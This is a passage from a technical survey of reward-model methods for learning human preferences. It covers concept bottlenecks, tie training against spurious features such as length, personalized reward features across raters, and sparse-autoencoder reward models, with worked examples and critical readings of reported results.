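The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent for Gemma 2B.

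| Training data | Preference head, trained alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute head, trained alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 comparisons, GPT ratings (UltraFeedback) | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 40,000 comparisons, human ratings (HelpSteer2) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |

Joint training helped the attribute head most. With Mistral 7B, that head's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9 with human ratings and from 76.3 to 80.7 with GPT ratings. The gain for the preference head is less certain because Zhang and colleagues took their baseline figures from the GRM experiments, and a standard model tuned by Xie and colleagues scored within a point of the joint model's 72.8. The claim that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM beats a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings is based on a 0.2-point difference in average score, 89.0 against 88.8.

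During policy training with SMORM on unfamiliar prompts, scores from a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, rose steadily. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models also worked well in policy training. But the averaged scores were worse than the standard reward model at picking the best of many answers, because the attribute model was weak.

Human attribute ratings take a lot of work to collect, since every answer needs several careful judgements. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated answers, compared with 240,000 in UltraFeedback. SMORM can use preference pairs that have no attribute ratings, because it learns the attributes from a separate dataset. Wrong ratings are a greater risk than missing ones. If raters tend to overrate the correctness of long answers, the squared error trains the backbone to mix length into its correctness feature.

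### Concepts the score must pass through

SMORM computes attributes alongside the score, so the score can still depend on anything in h. A concept bottleneck removes that freedom by computing the score from named concepts only. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, define the score as

r(prompt, answer) = Σ w_k(prompt) · c_k(prompt, answer)

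where c_k measures how strongly the answer shows concept k. The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a factual question than in a request for a poem. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each concept, which express its uncertainty.

A concept label states which of two answers is better on one concept, for example which is more coherent. With ten concepts, full labelling would take ten extra judgements per comparison. The training code therefore requests only the labels with the highest expected information gain:

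gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

Here p is the probability that the first answer wins on that concept, and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at p = 0.5. (The printed formula has the two terms the other way round, so it could never be positive.)

Suppose the average prediction is 0.5 for each of two possible queries. For the first query, every plausible version predicts 0.5, so both terms are 0.69 nats and the gain is zero. For the second, half the versions predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. Each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.33 nats, so the gain is 0.37. An answer to the second query would rule out many of the versions, so the code requests it first.

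The experiments used UltraFeedback comparisons, which GPT-4o labelled for ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose faster when labels were chosen by expected information gain than when they were chosen at random. A rule that combined a concept's uncertainty with its effect on the score came second, while uncertainty alone did not help much. Accuracy in predicting the overall preference was about the same under every rule.

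No people labelled concepts in this study, so it does not show how much human effort the method would save. The design allows for missing labels, but the researchers did not test the effect of wrong ones.

A concept trained on correct labels can still include a spurious feature, because the labels specify only which of two answers ranks higher. Suppose the network computes its "correctness" concept as correctness + 0.3 × length. The short, right answer in the toy example gets 1.03 and the long, wrong one gets 0.27, so the concept still ranks every right answer above every wrong one. But the long, right answer gets 1.27, more than the short, right one, so length affects the correctness score. Detecting this requires pairs of answers that are equally correct but differ in length.

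### Comparing one feature at a time

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, studied cases in which the features are already known. Their main example is choosing mushrooms by features such as colour, shape and smell. Besides asking which mushroom is better, they ask whose colour is better, whose shape is better, and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of one value per feature, and the loss is

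(1 − β) · Bradley–Terry loss on the mushrooms + β · Σ Bradley–Terry loss on each feature

with β = 0.5 in the experiments.

The researchers also ask annotators which features mattered, and infer that any feature an annotator does not mention was irrelevant to the choice. The training code then swaps the values of unmentioned features between the two items and keeps the label. In the toy example, a long, right answer beat a short, wrong one. If the annotator mentions only correctness, swapping the lengths creates a new pair in which a short, right answer beats a long, wrong one. This pair distinguishes model A, which scores correctness, from model B, which scores length, which no number of comparisons like the original could do. With six features and one mentioned, one answer can produce up to 31 new pairs.

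The inference can fail because people also leave out what they take for granted. If neither mushroom is poisonous, nobody would mention poison. Peng and colleagues guard against this by only swapping values between the two items in a pair. Swapping two equal values changes nothing, whereas filling in arbitrary values would teach the model that poison doesn't matter. Swapping can still produce a wrong label when someone names only one of their reasons. Suppose a mushroom won by 1 point on taste and 2 on size, and the person mentioned only taste. After the sizes are swapped, the other mushroom is ahead by 1 point overall, but the pair keeps its old label.

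With simulated answers, the combined method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone to learn accurate rewards. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because most features could then be swapped. The method also beat comparisons alone in a flight-booking task with real people's descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

The user study had 36 participants, recruited online, in three groups of 12. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared features, and the third did both and described the important features in words. Each person answered 30 queries. The reward models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, again mainly when few features mattered.

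People who compared features as well as mushrooms took longer than those who compared only mushrooms (p = 0.03) and found the task harder (p = 0.02). Those who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time (p = 0.41), difficulty (p = 0.43) or frustration (p = 0.19). This is odd, because they had the most work, but with 12 people per group, chance differences between participants could explain it. The study also gave everyone a reward function and taught them to calculate tastiness from it, so it tested whether people can report preferences they were given, which is easier than working out why they prefer something.

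The main limitation is that the features must be known and their values must be possible to swap. Peng and colleagues note that it would be hard to swap the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else.

### Reasons as directions in the embedding

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* removes that requirement with a method called ReCouPLe. An annotator adds a short reason to a comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions". A frozen text encoder turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network turns the robot's trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, and the reward is φ·θ.

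ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part perpendicular to it:

φ_along = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_along

For φ = (3, 4) and ψ = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and ‖ψ‖² is 1, so φ_along = (3, 0) and φ_rest = (0, 4). If θ = (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 3.5, with 1.5 from the reason and 2 from everything else.

Suppose this trajectory won against one with φ = (1, 5), whose reward of 3 consists of 0.5 and 2.5. Three losses then shape the network:

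- **Reason loss.** This is the Bradley–Terry loss on the reason parts alone. Their difference is 1, so the loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31. Lowering it makes the stated reason explain the choice.
- **Consistency loss.** The equality version penalizes the squared difference between the remaining parts, here (2 − 2.5)² = 0.25. The inequality version only asks the reason to favour the winner by more than the rest does. The two differences are 1 and −0.5, which gives −log σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20, plus an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss of 0.47 on the full rewards.
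- **Ratio loss.** The reason supplies 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%, of the winner's reward. A penalty applies above a set limit, so the network cannot move the whole reward into the reason part.

The equality version suits data in which each preference depends almost entirely on one reason. If an annotator cared about both collisions and speed but mentioned only collisions, the equality version penalizes a legitimate difference in speed.

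The first tests deliberately linked size to colour during training, so that a model could confuse the two. A simulated robot had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. A program supplied the preferences and always gave the cube's larger size as the reason. The table shows percentage accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours, averaged over the tasks. State inputs are numerical descriptions of the scene.

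| Reward model | State, 2 tasks | State, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, one model per task | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Standard loss, shared model | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Shared model, extra loss on reasons, no split | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

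The equality version did best or tied for best in every column. Its lead was wide with two tasks but only 1.4 points with four tasks and state inputs. Without the consistency loss, accuracy on state inputs fell to about 73% with two tasks and 75% with four, so stating the reason for a preference is not enough unless the loss also removes the influence of all other features.

The meaning of the words may have contributed less than it seems. The text encoder never received the robot's observations, so no loss requires the direction ψ to encode size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could encode redness along ψ and satisfy all three losses. Using the same reason in tasks with opposite colours makes size the simpler explanation. Replacing the reason with a meaningless phrase would test how much its meaning adds.

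For the transfer test, the researchers trained the reward model on three simulated tasks, with 2,000 comparisons each: pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall. They then tested it on picking and placing without a wall, for which it had received no comparisons. A program picked the reasons at random, favouring the parts of the true reward that contributed most to the winner's lead. Accuracy on the new task was 66.3% for the equality version and 62.7% for the inequality version, compared with 54.7% for the shared standard model. Random guessing gives 50%, so the transfer is modest. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often.

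The inequality version did better than the equality version when there were several different reasons and a misleading background colour. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, it scored 79.3% and 90.0% on the two pushing tasks, while the shared standard model scored 36.7% and 22.7%.

ReCouPLe uses a one-sentence reason for each comparison, but it still works when many comparisons lack one. On the two-task set-up with state inputs, accuracy at picking the larger cube was 82.0% when every comparison had a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did, compared with 60.0% for the shared standard model. Using 16 paraphrases of the reason raised accuracy to 86.7%, so the method does not depend on exact wording. These tests cover missing and reworded reasons but not false ones. If a person invented a plausible reason after choosing, the reason loss would train the model to rely on the wrong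 feature. Programs generated all the reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that real ones may be noisy or costly.

### What a tie rules out

An annotator who has no preference between two answers also provides information about which features matter. Suppose the annotator finds the short, right answer and the long, right one equally good. The answers differ only in length, by 0.8, so the score should not depend on length.

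The original toy comparison required only that w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.8, where w₁ is the weight on correctness and w₂ the weight on length. The tie adds the constraint 0.8w₂ = 0, so only model A's weights, (0.8, 0), satisfy both. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an online post about this method, explains that, in general, a preference restricts the weights to one side of a boundary, while a tie puts them on it.

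The Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, but a random label works. If each answer wins half the time, the expected loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the score difference. This is lowest at m = 0. Model B has a difference of 0.8 and a loss of 0.77, while model A has a difference of 0 and the minimum loss of 0.69.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this method, called tie training, for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With fixed features, its loss has the same form as the loss for a linear reward head. When score differences are small and spurious differences are equally large in every direction, ties shrink the spurious weights to at most this fraction of their former size:

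αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

Here α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, λ is the average squared spurious difference in those comparisons, and s is the same average for the ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and s is five times λ, the fraction is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25), or 0.375. Ties therefore help most when the tied answers differ a lot in the spurious feature.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recommended hotels. A formula based on properties such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant properties such as lobby size were closely correlated with quality. When the researchers reversed that relationship, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary training and 86.7% with ties added. Accuracy on data like the training data stayed at about 92%. In a separate test of a small neural network, increasing the ordinary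 comparisons from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy at about 25% when the relationship was reversed, while making a quarter of the data ties raised it to about 70%.

These ties came from constructed data, but collecting them from people could be inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues already let people rate two clips as equal. The online post suggests letting annotators do the same for answers, and reports an impression that some companies collect such verdicts but exclude them from training. Xie and colleagues, for instance, removed pairs with identical ratings from their data. Forcing annotators to choose between nearly equal answers would be riskier, because length or flattery could easily sway them.

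*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels the answer with the less favoured style as the winner of every tie, and weights the ties so that they cancel the average style difference in the ordinary comparisons. Unlike random labelling, this requires knowing which feature is spurious. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the preference model so that it assigns a probability to a tie. In translation and summarization, adding labelled ties reduced performance with standard DPO but not with the modified versions. Adding ties to the standard loss may therefore reduce performance in a way that the hotel experiment did not reveal.

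### Choosing which ties to train on

Some ties change the model much more than others. If a model already gives two tied answers equal scores, training on that tie has no expected effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on ordinary comparisons, uses it to select ties from a pool, then trains a new model on the comparisons and the selected ties.

Spurious reliance here is the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score difference. The first selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce it. The estimate depends on how far apart the model scores the two answers, and on whether closing that gap reduces spurious reliance overall once the other weights have adjusted. Some ties increase it, because reducing the weight on one feature can shift weight to another.

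This estimate requires gradients and an approximation of the loss's curvature. A rule that needs less computation picks the ties with the largest absolute score difference, |m|. If the spurious differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the training data, the expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 3 then has about six times the expected benefit of one with m = 1.

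Both rules beat random selection. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 500 ties and the spurious correlation reversed at test time.

| Task | Random ties | Largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

In the emoji task's training data, the safer of two answers always won and usually contained more emojis. The rule that takes less compute needed 300 ties on the hotel task and 500 on the emoji task to outperform random selection with 750. On the emoji task it also outperformed the rule that takes more compute, so the approximations in that rule lose some of its theoretical advantage.

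The researchers created every tie by changing irrelevant properties of a winning answer, for example by deleting all its emojis. Annotators didn't have to judge whether the two versions were equally good, but someone had to know which properties were irrelevant. The study does not establish how to build reliable ties for ordinary text or how many to use.

Errors would matter more if human annotators declared the ties. Suppose an annotator impressed by length calls a short, right answer (correctness 1, length 0.1) equal to a long, mostly wrong one (0.2, 0.9). That tie implies w₁ = w₂, and together with the original comparison it gives both features a weight of 0.44. Ties can remove the reward for features that mislead a hasty judge, but not for features that also mislead the careful judge who declared the tie. The online post accepts a version of this limit in its comments.

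Selecting the ties with the largest score differences could concentrate such errors. A large difference between supposedly equal answers may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, or that the answers were never equal and the scores reflect a real difference. The selection rule picks up both kinds of pair. Having people check the selected ties again would address this, and would take little extra work for a few hundred ties.

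## Learning shared features from many people's comparisons

A cheaper extra label is an anonymous ID for the person who made each comparison. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward model that favours the first answer disappoints the same 49% every time. A model that uses the ID to predict each person's preferences can satisfy both groups, but only if its features distinguish them.

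Most methods of this kind write person u's reward as

r_u(answer) = w_u · φ(answer)

where φ is a vector of d features shared by everyone, and w_u holds that person's own weights. The standard reward model gives everyone the same w.

### Two people and two features

Suppose Maya and Tom both care about correctness, but Maya likes long answers and Tom likes short ones. Their weights on correctness and length are (1, 0.5) for Maya and (1, −0.5) for Tom.

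| Answer | Correctness | Length | Maya's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Short and right | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Maya prefers the long, correct answer to the short, correct one with probability σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60, and Tom with probability 0.40. If they judge the same pairs and their labels are pooled, each of these two answers is preferred about half the time. The score that best fits the pooled labels ignores length, so training does not push the backbone to encode length. If the labels are kept separate by person, no single feature can fit both people.

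Enough comparisons from Maya alone would reveal only her score, which is one direction in the feature space. Adding Tom's comparisons reveals a second direction. The average of their scores is correctness, and the difference between them is length. In general, comparisons from people whose weights span d dimensions determine d features, if the comparisons cover enough different answers. A third person with weights (2, 1) would add no new direction, because those are Maya's weights doubled.

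As with a single reward, the comparisons determine the features only up to an invertible linear change. Someone who didn't know the weights could use Maya's score as the first feature and Tom's as the second, with weights (1, 0) for Maya and (0, 1) for Tom, and fit every comparison equally well. The comparisons therefore don't determine the features' names, signs or scales, the distances between answers, or any properties that nobody's weights depend on.

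Knowing who made each comparison doesn't help separate properties that always occur together. If length sways everyone in the same way, their bias looks like any other shared preference.

### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call their version a reward-feature model. They replace the single output of a reward model with d outputs, the features, and give each rater a weight vector. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss with each rater's own weights:

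loss = −log σ(w_u · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)))

Maya's labels push the features along (1, 0.5) and Tom's along (1, −0.5), so together they train both dimensions.

For a new person, engineers freeze the features and fit only that person's d weights. Fitting them is a logistic regression, which is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

The theory asks how far the average loss on the training data can be from the expected loss on new people. For a fixed predictor, m raters and n comparisons per rater, the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

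(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of the loss among one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and V_between is the variance of the average loss from person to person. The losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.067 with 60 raters and 10 comparisons each. Collecting 1,000 comparisons from each rater lowers it only to 0.061, because more comparisons from the same people don't show how other people differ from them. Spreading the original 600 comparisons over 600 raters lowers it to 0.027.

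The bound is smallest with one comparison per rater, but that isn't enough to train a reward-feature model. The bound takes the predictor as given, whereas training has to estimate each rater's 32 weights, and one comparison provides little information about them.

### Experiments with simulated raters

The main experiments used pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, with preferences from simulated raters instead of humans. A program measured 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different raters. Barreto and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 60 raters and tested it on 500 new ones. The model learned 32 features without access to the 13 properties.

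| Comparisons from the new rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on that rater's other preferences (%) | 54.8 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 79.0 |

The standard model, trained without rater identities, scored 62.6%. Personalization did worse than this model with five comparisons and clearly better with ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten of the rater's comparisons in the prompt, performed at about chance.

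One control tested whether rater identities had improved the features themselves. The researchers froze the standard model's features and fitted a new head for each new rater. With ten comparisons per rater, accuracy was 62.9%, no better than without personalization. They conclude that features trained on pooled labels do not capture how people differ. That is plausible, but the control had to fit 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, while the reward-feature model had to fit only 32. A fairer control would first compress the pooled features to 32 dimensions.

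In a second set of experiments, existing reward models acted as the raters. The researchers trained on all but one of them, then used 50 comparisons to predict the preferences of the one left out. The reward-feature model matched or beat the standard model in most cases. These raters had learned from human data, but each reflects a group's average preferences. The researchers also kept only pairs on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority.

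### A recovery theorem and its assumptions

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, had already proved that many people's comparisons can recover shared features. Their model computes k features from a frozen backbone's hidden state and gives each of N people k weights. The proof that the features can be recovered relies on three assumptions:

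- **Realizability.** Everyone's true reward is a weighted sum of the same k features, and the network can represent those features.
- **Diversity.** People's weights cover all k directions, with none of the directions nearly empty.
- **Uniqueness.** If two feature networks give nearly the same rewards for a diverse set of weights, their features differ only by a rotation or reflection, apart from a small error.

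The learned features then match the true ones up to a rotation or reflection, with an error that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The guarantee extends to the policies trained on the rewards under a fourth assumption, that there are enough comparisons to estimate how the features vary together.

This result is stronger than recovery up to any invertible change, because a rotation preserves distances. The extra strength comes from the uniqueness assumption, which excludes any network that merely stretches a feature. The comparisons could not rule out such networks. Park and colleagues show that the assumption holds for linear features whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, provided that the inputs vary in every direction.

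In the linear case, sharing features greatly reduces the number of parameters to learn. With a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, 10 features and 1,000 people, the shared model has about 51,000 parameters, while separate reward heads would have 4.1 million. But each person's weights must still be learned from that person's own comparisons. Park and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no method can bring a personal policy's shortfall below a constant times √(k/n), where k is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person.

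Realizability is also a strong assumption, because two people might mean different things by a "clear" answer. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes it by sharing only part of the update to the backbone's weights. Person u's update is the product of a matrix B, common to everyone, and a personal matrix W_u, so the features can differ between people. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, this method reached 74.7% accuracy with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method.

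### LoRe's shared basis

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the same model in *LoRe*, starting from recommendation systems. Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. If the table has rank B, every row is a weighted combination of B basis rows. There are too many possible answers to store a column for each, so LoRe trains a network to compute an answer's B basis rewards from the hidden state.

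LoRe requires each person's weights to be at least zero and to sum to one, so everyone's reward is a mixture of the basis rewards. Suppose the basis consists of Maya's and Tom's rewards. Someone with feature weights (1, −1), who dislikes length more than Tom does, would need −0.5 of Maya's reward and 1.5 of Tom's. LoRe doesn't allow the negative weight, so the basis would have to include someone more extreme. With only one basis reward, LoRe can't represent opposite tastes.

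Bose and colleagues report better predictions for new users than earlier methods, but a fault in the released code casts doubt on their accuracy figures. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that the code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so only rejected answers contained list brackets and quotation marks. After they corrected the format, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that this fault explains the higher published figures.

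The fault acted as a perfect spurious feature. Because it affected every user's comparisons in the same way, all the basis rewards converged on the formatting, even though the data recorded who made each comparison.

### Separating common from personal directions

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, allows negative weights and splits each person's weights into two parts:

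w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is person u's deviation from it. For Maya and Tom, w̄ is (1, 0), and their deviations are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), respectively. They weight correctness equally but give length opposite weights.

If V is the matrix whose columns are the basis directions in the hidden state h, person u's reward is h·V(w̄ + δ_u). Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the size of each part:

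λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · average of ‖Vδ_u‖²

Without the penalties, the split between w̄ and the δ_u would not be unique, because subtracting any vector from w̄ and adding it to everyone's δ_u would leave every reward unchanged. With the settings chosen for the real data (0.01 and 10), w̄ is almost exactly the average of people's weights.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to human comparisons from PRISM (1,029 people) and from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries (200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each). They took the hidden states from a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. On Community Alignment, the reward model's own head predicted 64.0% of held-out preferences, LoRe about 61% and the new method about 67%.

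The gain came entirely from the population term, as setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Personal terms didn't help even the people with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting δ_u to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the population direction alone, and fitting it to 50 did not improve it.

The lead over LoRe is weak evidence about the two designs, because the researchers tuned their own penalties but ran LoRe with none, and LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons. A penalty would have pulled LoRe's basis towards the pretrained head. The researchers therefore call running without one the most favourable setting for LoRe, but LoRe scored below the pretrained head, so a penalty might have helped.

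Two controls tested whether the method could detect personal preferences if they existed. In the first, a synthetic population of 60 users, each user's own direction predicted their preferences 40 points better than another user's did. In the second, the researchers gave two groups of PRISM users opposite preferences along one direction of the hidden states. Personal directions then reached 88%, compared with 57% for a single shared direction. On the original data from PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own direction had no advantage over someone else's.

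The method can therefore detect strong, simple disagreements in data of this kind. Eldagla and colleagues note that it could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences. The frozen backbone may be one reason, because it came from a reward model with a single head. If pooled training removes the features on which people differ, as Barreto and colleagues suspect, no choice of personal weights can recover them. Training the backbone on PRISM with rater identities and repeating the comparison with δ_u set to zero would test this explanation.

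### Learning the encoder without preferences

A robotics method takes the opposite approach and keeps preferences out of the features. In Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, the encoder learns from everyone's recorded trajectories with the labels removed. From the robot's current state and action, it predicts how the state will change in the next step. The researchers then freeze it and train a few small decoders, each of which computes a reward for one group of users:

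1. Each user joins the group whose decoder best explains that user's labels.
2. Each decoder trains on its own group's labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that small groups don't overfit.
3. The two steps repeat until the stopping rule is met.

Neither wrong labels nor spurious links between labels and behaviour can distort these features. SIRL's features were also shared among users, but they depended on people's similarity judgements. Here nobody indicates what matters, so the encoder could omit a property that people care about if it doesn't help predict movement.

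The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots and 30 scripted users. Each user marked 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad, rather than comparing pairs. A user's satisfaction was their true score, from 0 to 1, for the behaviour of their group's policy. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an ordinary one reduced average satisfaction from 0.77 to 0.64 for the one-legged Hopper, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for HalfCheetah. Predicting movement is a natural way to learn features for these tasks, since the scripted users cared about properties such as stability and speed. Preferences about text may have less to do with the features that help a language model predict the next word.

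### Few comparisons and rare preferences

Personal weights are least reliable for people who have made only a few comparisons. With five comparisons, both the reward-feature model and Reward Basis Decomposition did worse than a model of the average person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) attributes part of the problem to fitting each person's weights in isolation and as a single point, without measuring uncertainty. A model that tracked this uncertainty could keep a person's weights close to the population's until their comparisons gave enough evidence to move away.

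The learned features can miss rare preferences altogether. Suppose 50 people share Maya's weights and 50 share Tom's. Park and colleagues' diversity condition sums everyone's squared weights along the direction where that sum is smallest, and requires the total to be at least some fixed fraction of N/k, which is 50 here. The total for this group is 25. With 99 people like Maya and one like Tom, it falls to 0.8, and a second feature is barely distinguishable in the data, even though Tom cares about length as much as before.

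Once the features are frozen, the model can represent a new person's preferences only by combining features learned from earlier raters. Barreto and colleagues say their model can adapt to people whose preferences are not reflected in the training data. Their experiments support this for new combinations of the 13 properties the training raters used, since every new rater judged by those properties too. A harder test would use new raters who care about a property that no training rater cared about.

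Sorting people into groups doesn't remove the problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged Ant robot, average satisfaction was 0.47, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30% of users.

### Naming the learned directions

Because of the invertible change, a single learned feature can't be read as a criterion that people use, although Barreto and colleagues suggest reading features this way. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the population direction and each person's overall direction, which the change does not affect.

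Even these are hard to name. The researchers compared the population direction with directions for 11 concepts, such as confidence and fluency. To find each concept's direction, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of answers that differed in that concept, then averaged the difference between the two answers' hidden states. The population direction was closer to seven of the concept directions than random directions were, but the reported cosine similarities were only about 0.03 to 0.08.

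The concept directions also depended on which model wrote the examples. For six concepts, the researchers gave a second model identical instructions. The two versions of a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, and for repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Directions computed from two halves of one model's examples had a similarity of about 0.95, so noise was not the main cause. A direction labelled "confidence" therefore partly reflects how one language model writes confident text, and the people who made the comparisons might not recognise it as a reason for their choices.

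## Computing the score from sparse, readable features

Learned directions are hard to name partly because a hidden state encodes many properties in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these properties by rewriting the hidden state as a few active entries from a very large set. Researchers then describe each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, people name the concepts before training.

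### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, and b is a learned vector. TopK keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖². Each column of D is the direction that one entry adds to the reconstruction. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the entries, so an entry stays active only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases the penalty.

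Suppose h has two numbers, b is zero, and the encoder and decoder share three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For h = (1.3, 1.5), the encoder computes 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. With K = 1, the sparsity rule keeps only the third entry, and the decoder returns about (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of 0.02. The first two entries would rebuild h exactly, but the rule allows only one.

Rotating every hidden state, along with the encoder and decoder, leaves the sparse entries and the reconstruction loss unchanged. Sparsity can therefore identify directions that preference comparisons do not determine. But the encoder and decoder are trained without human judgements, so the entries may not match the properties people care about. Preference data are used afterwards, either to learn a weight for each entry or to select entries that differ between chosen and rejected answers.

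### A toy score

Take a long, right answer with three active entries.

| Entry | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Great length | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Polite closing line | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The score is 1.35. A short answer with the same result and closing line scores 0.90, so the model predicts that the long one wins with probability σ(0.45) ≈ 0.61. Setting the weight on length to zero lowers the long answer's score to 0.90, which ties it with the short answer. This takes no retraining, but it works only if no other active entry responds to length.

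### SARM: a score that passes through the entries

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder's encoder into a reward model, which they call SARM. Training has two stages:

1. Llama 3 reads 50 million sequences of ordinary web text. The researchers train a TopK autoencoder on the hidden states that a middle layer produces at the ends of sentences. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 entries, and at most 192 are active at once.
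2. They discard the decoder and every backbone layer above the middle one, freeze the encoder, and add a linear head with one weight per entry. The remaining backbone layers and the head then train on 80,000 Skywork comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The score is Σ w_i z_i at the answer's last token, so anyone can trace it by listing the active entries and their weights. To label the entries, the researchers ran SARM on a separate preference benchmark and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages activating each entry had in common. An entry labelled "calculations and programming" had a weight of +0.0008, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" had a weight of −0.0009.

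Editing a weight changes the model's preferences. In one test, the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety-related entry by a constant. Scores rose clearly for the preferred answers to safety prompts in RewardBench 2, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. Editing a weight does not affect answers where its entry is inactive, so the result suggests that this entry was rarely strongly active in other answers. The test covered only one entry, and the researchers did not report whether the edit improved the model's rankings.

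The table compares SARM on RewardBench 2 with a conventional reward model trained on the same Skywork comparisons.

| Category | SARM, half of an 8B backbone | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 |
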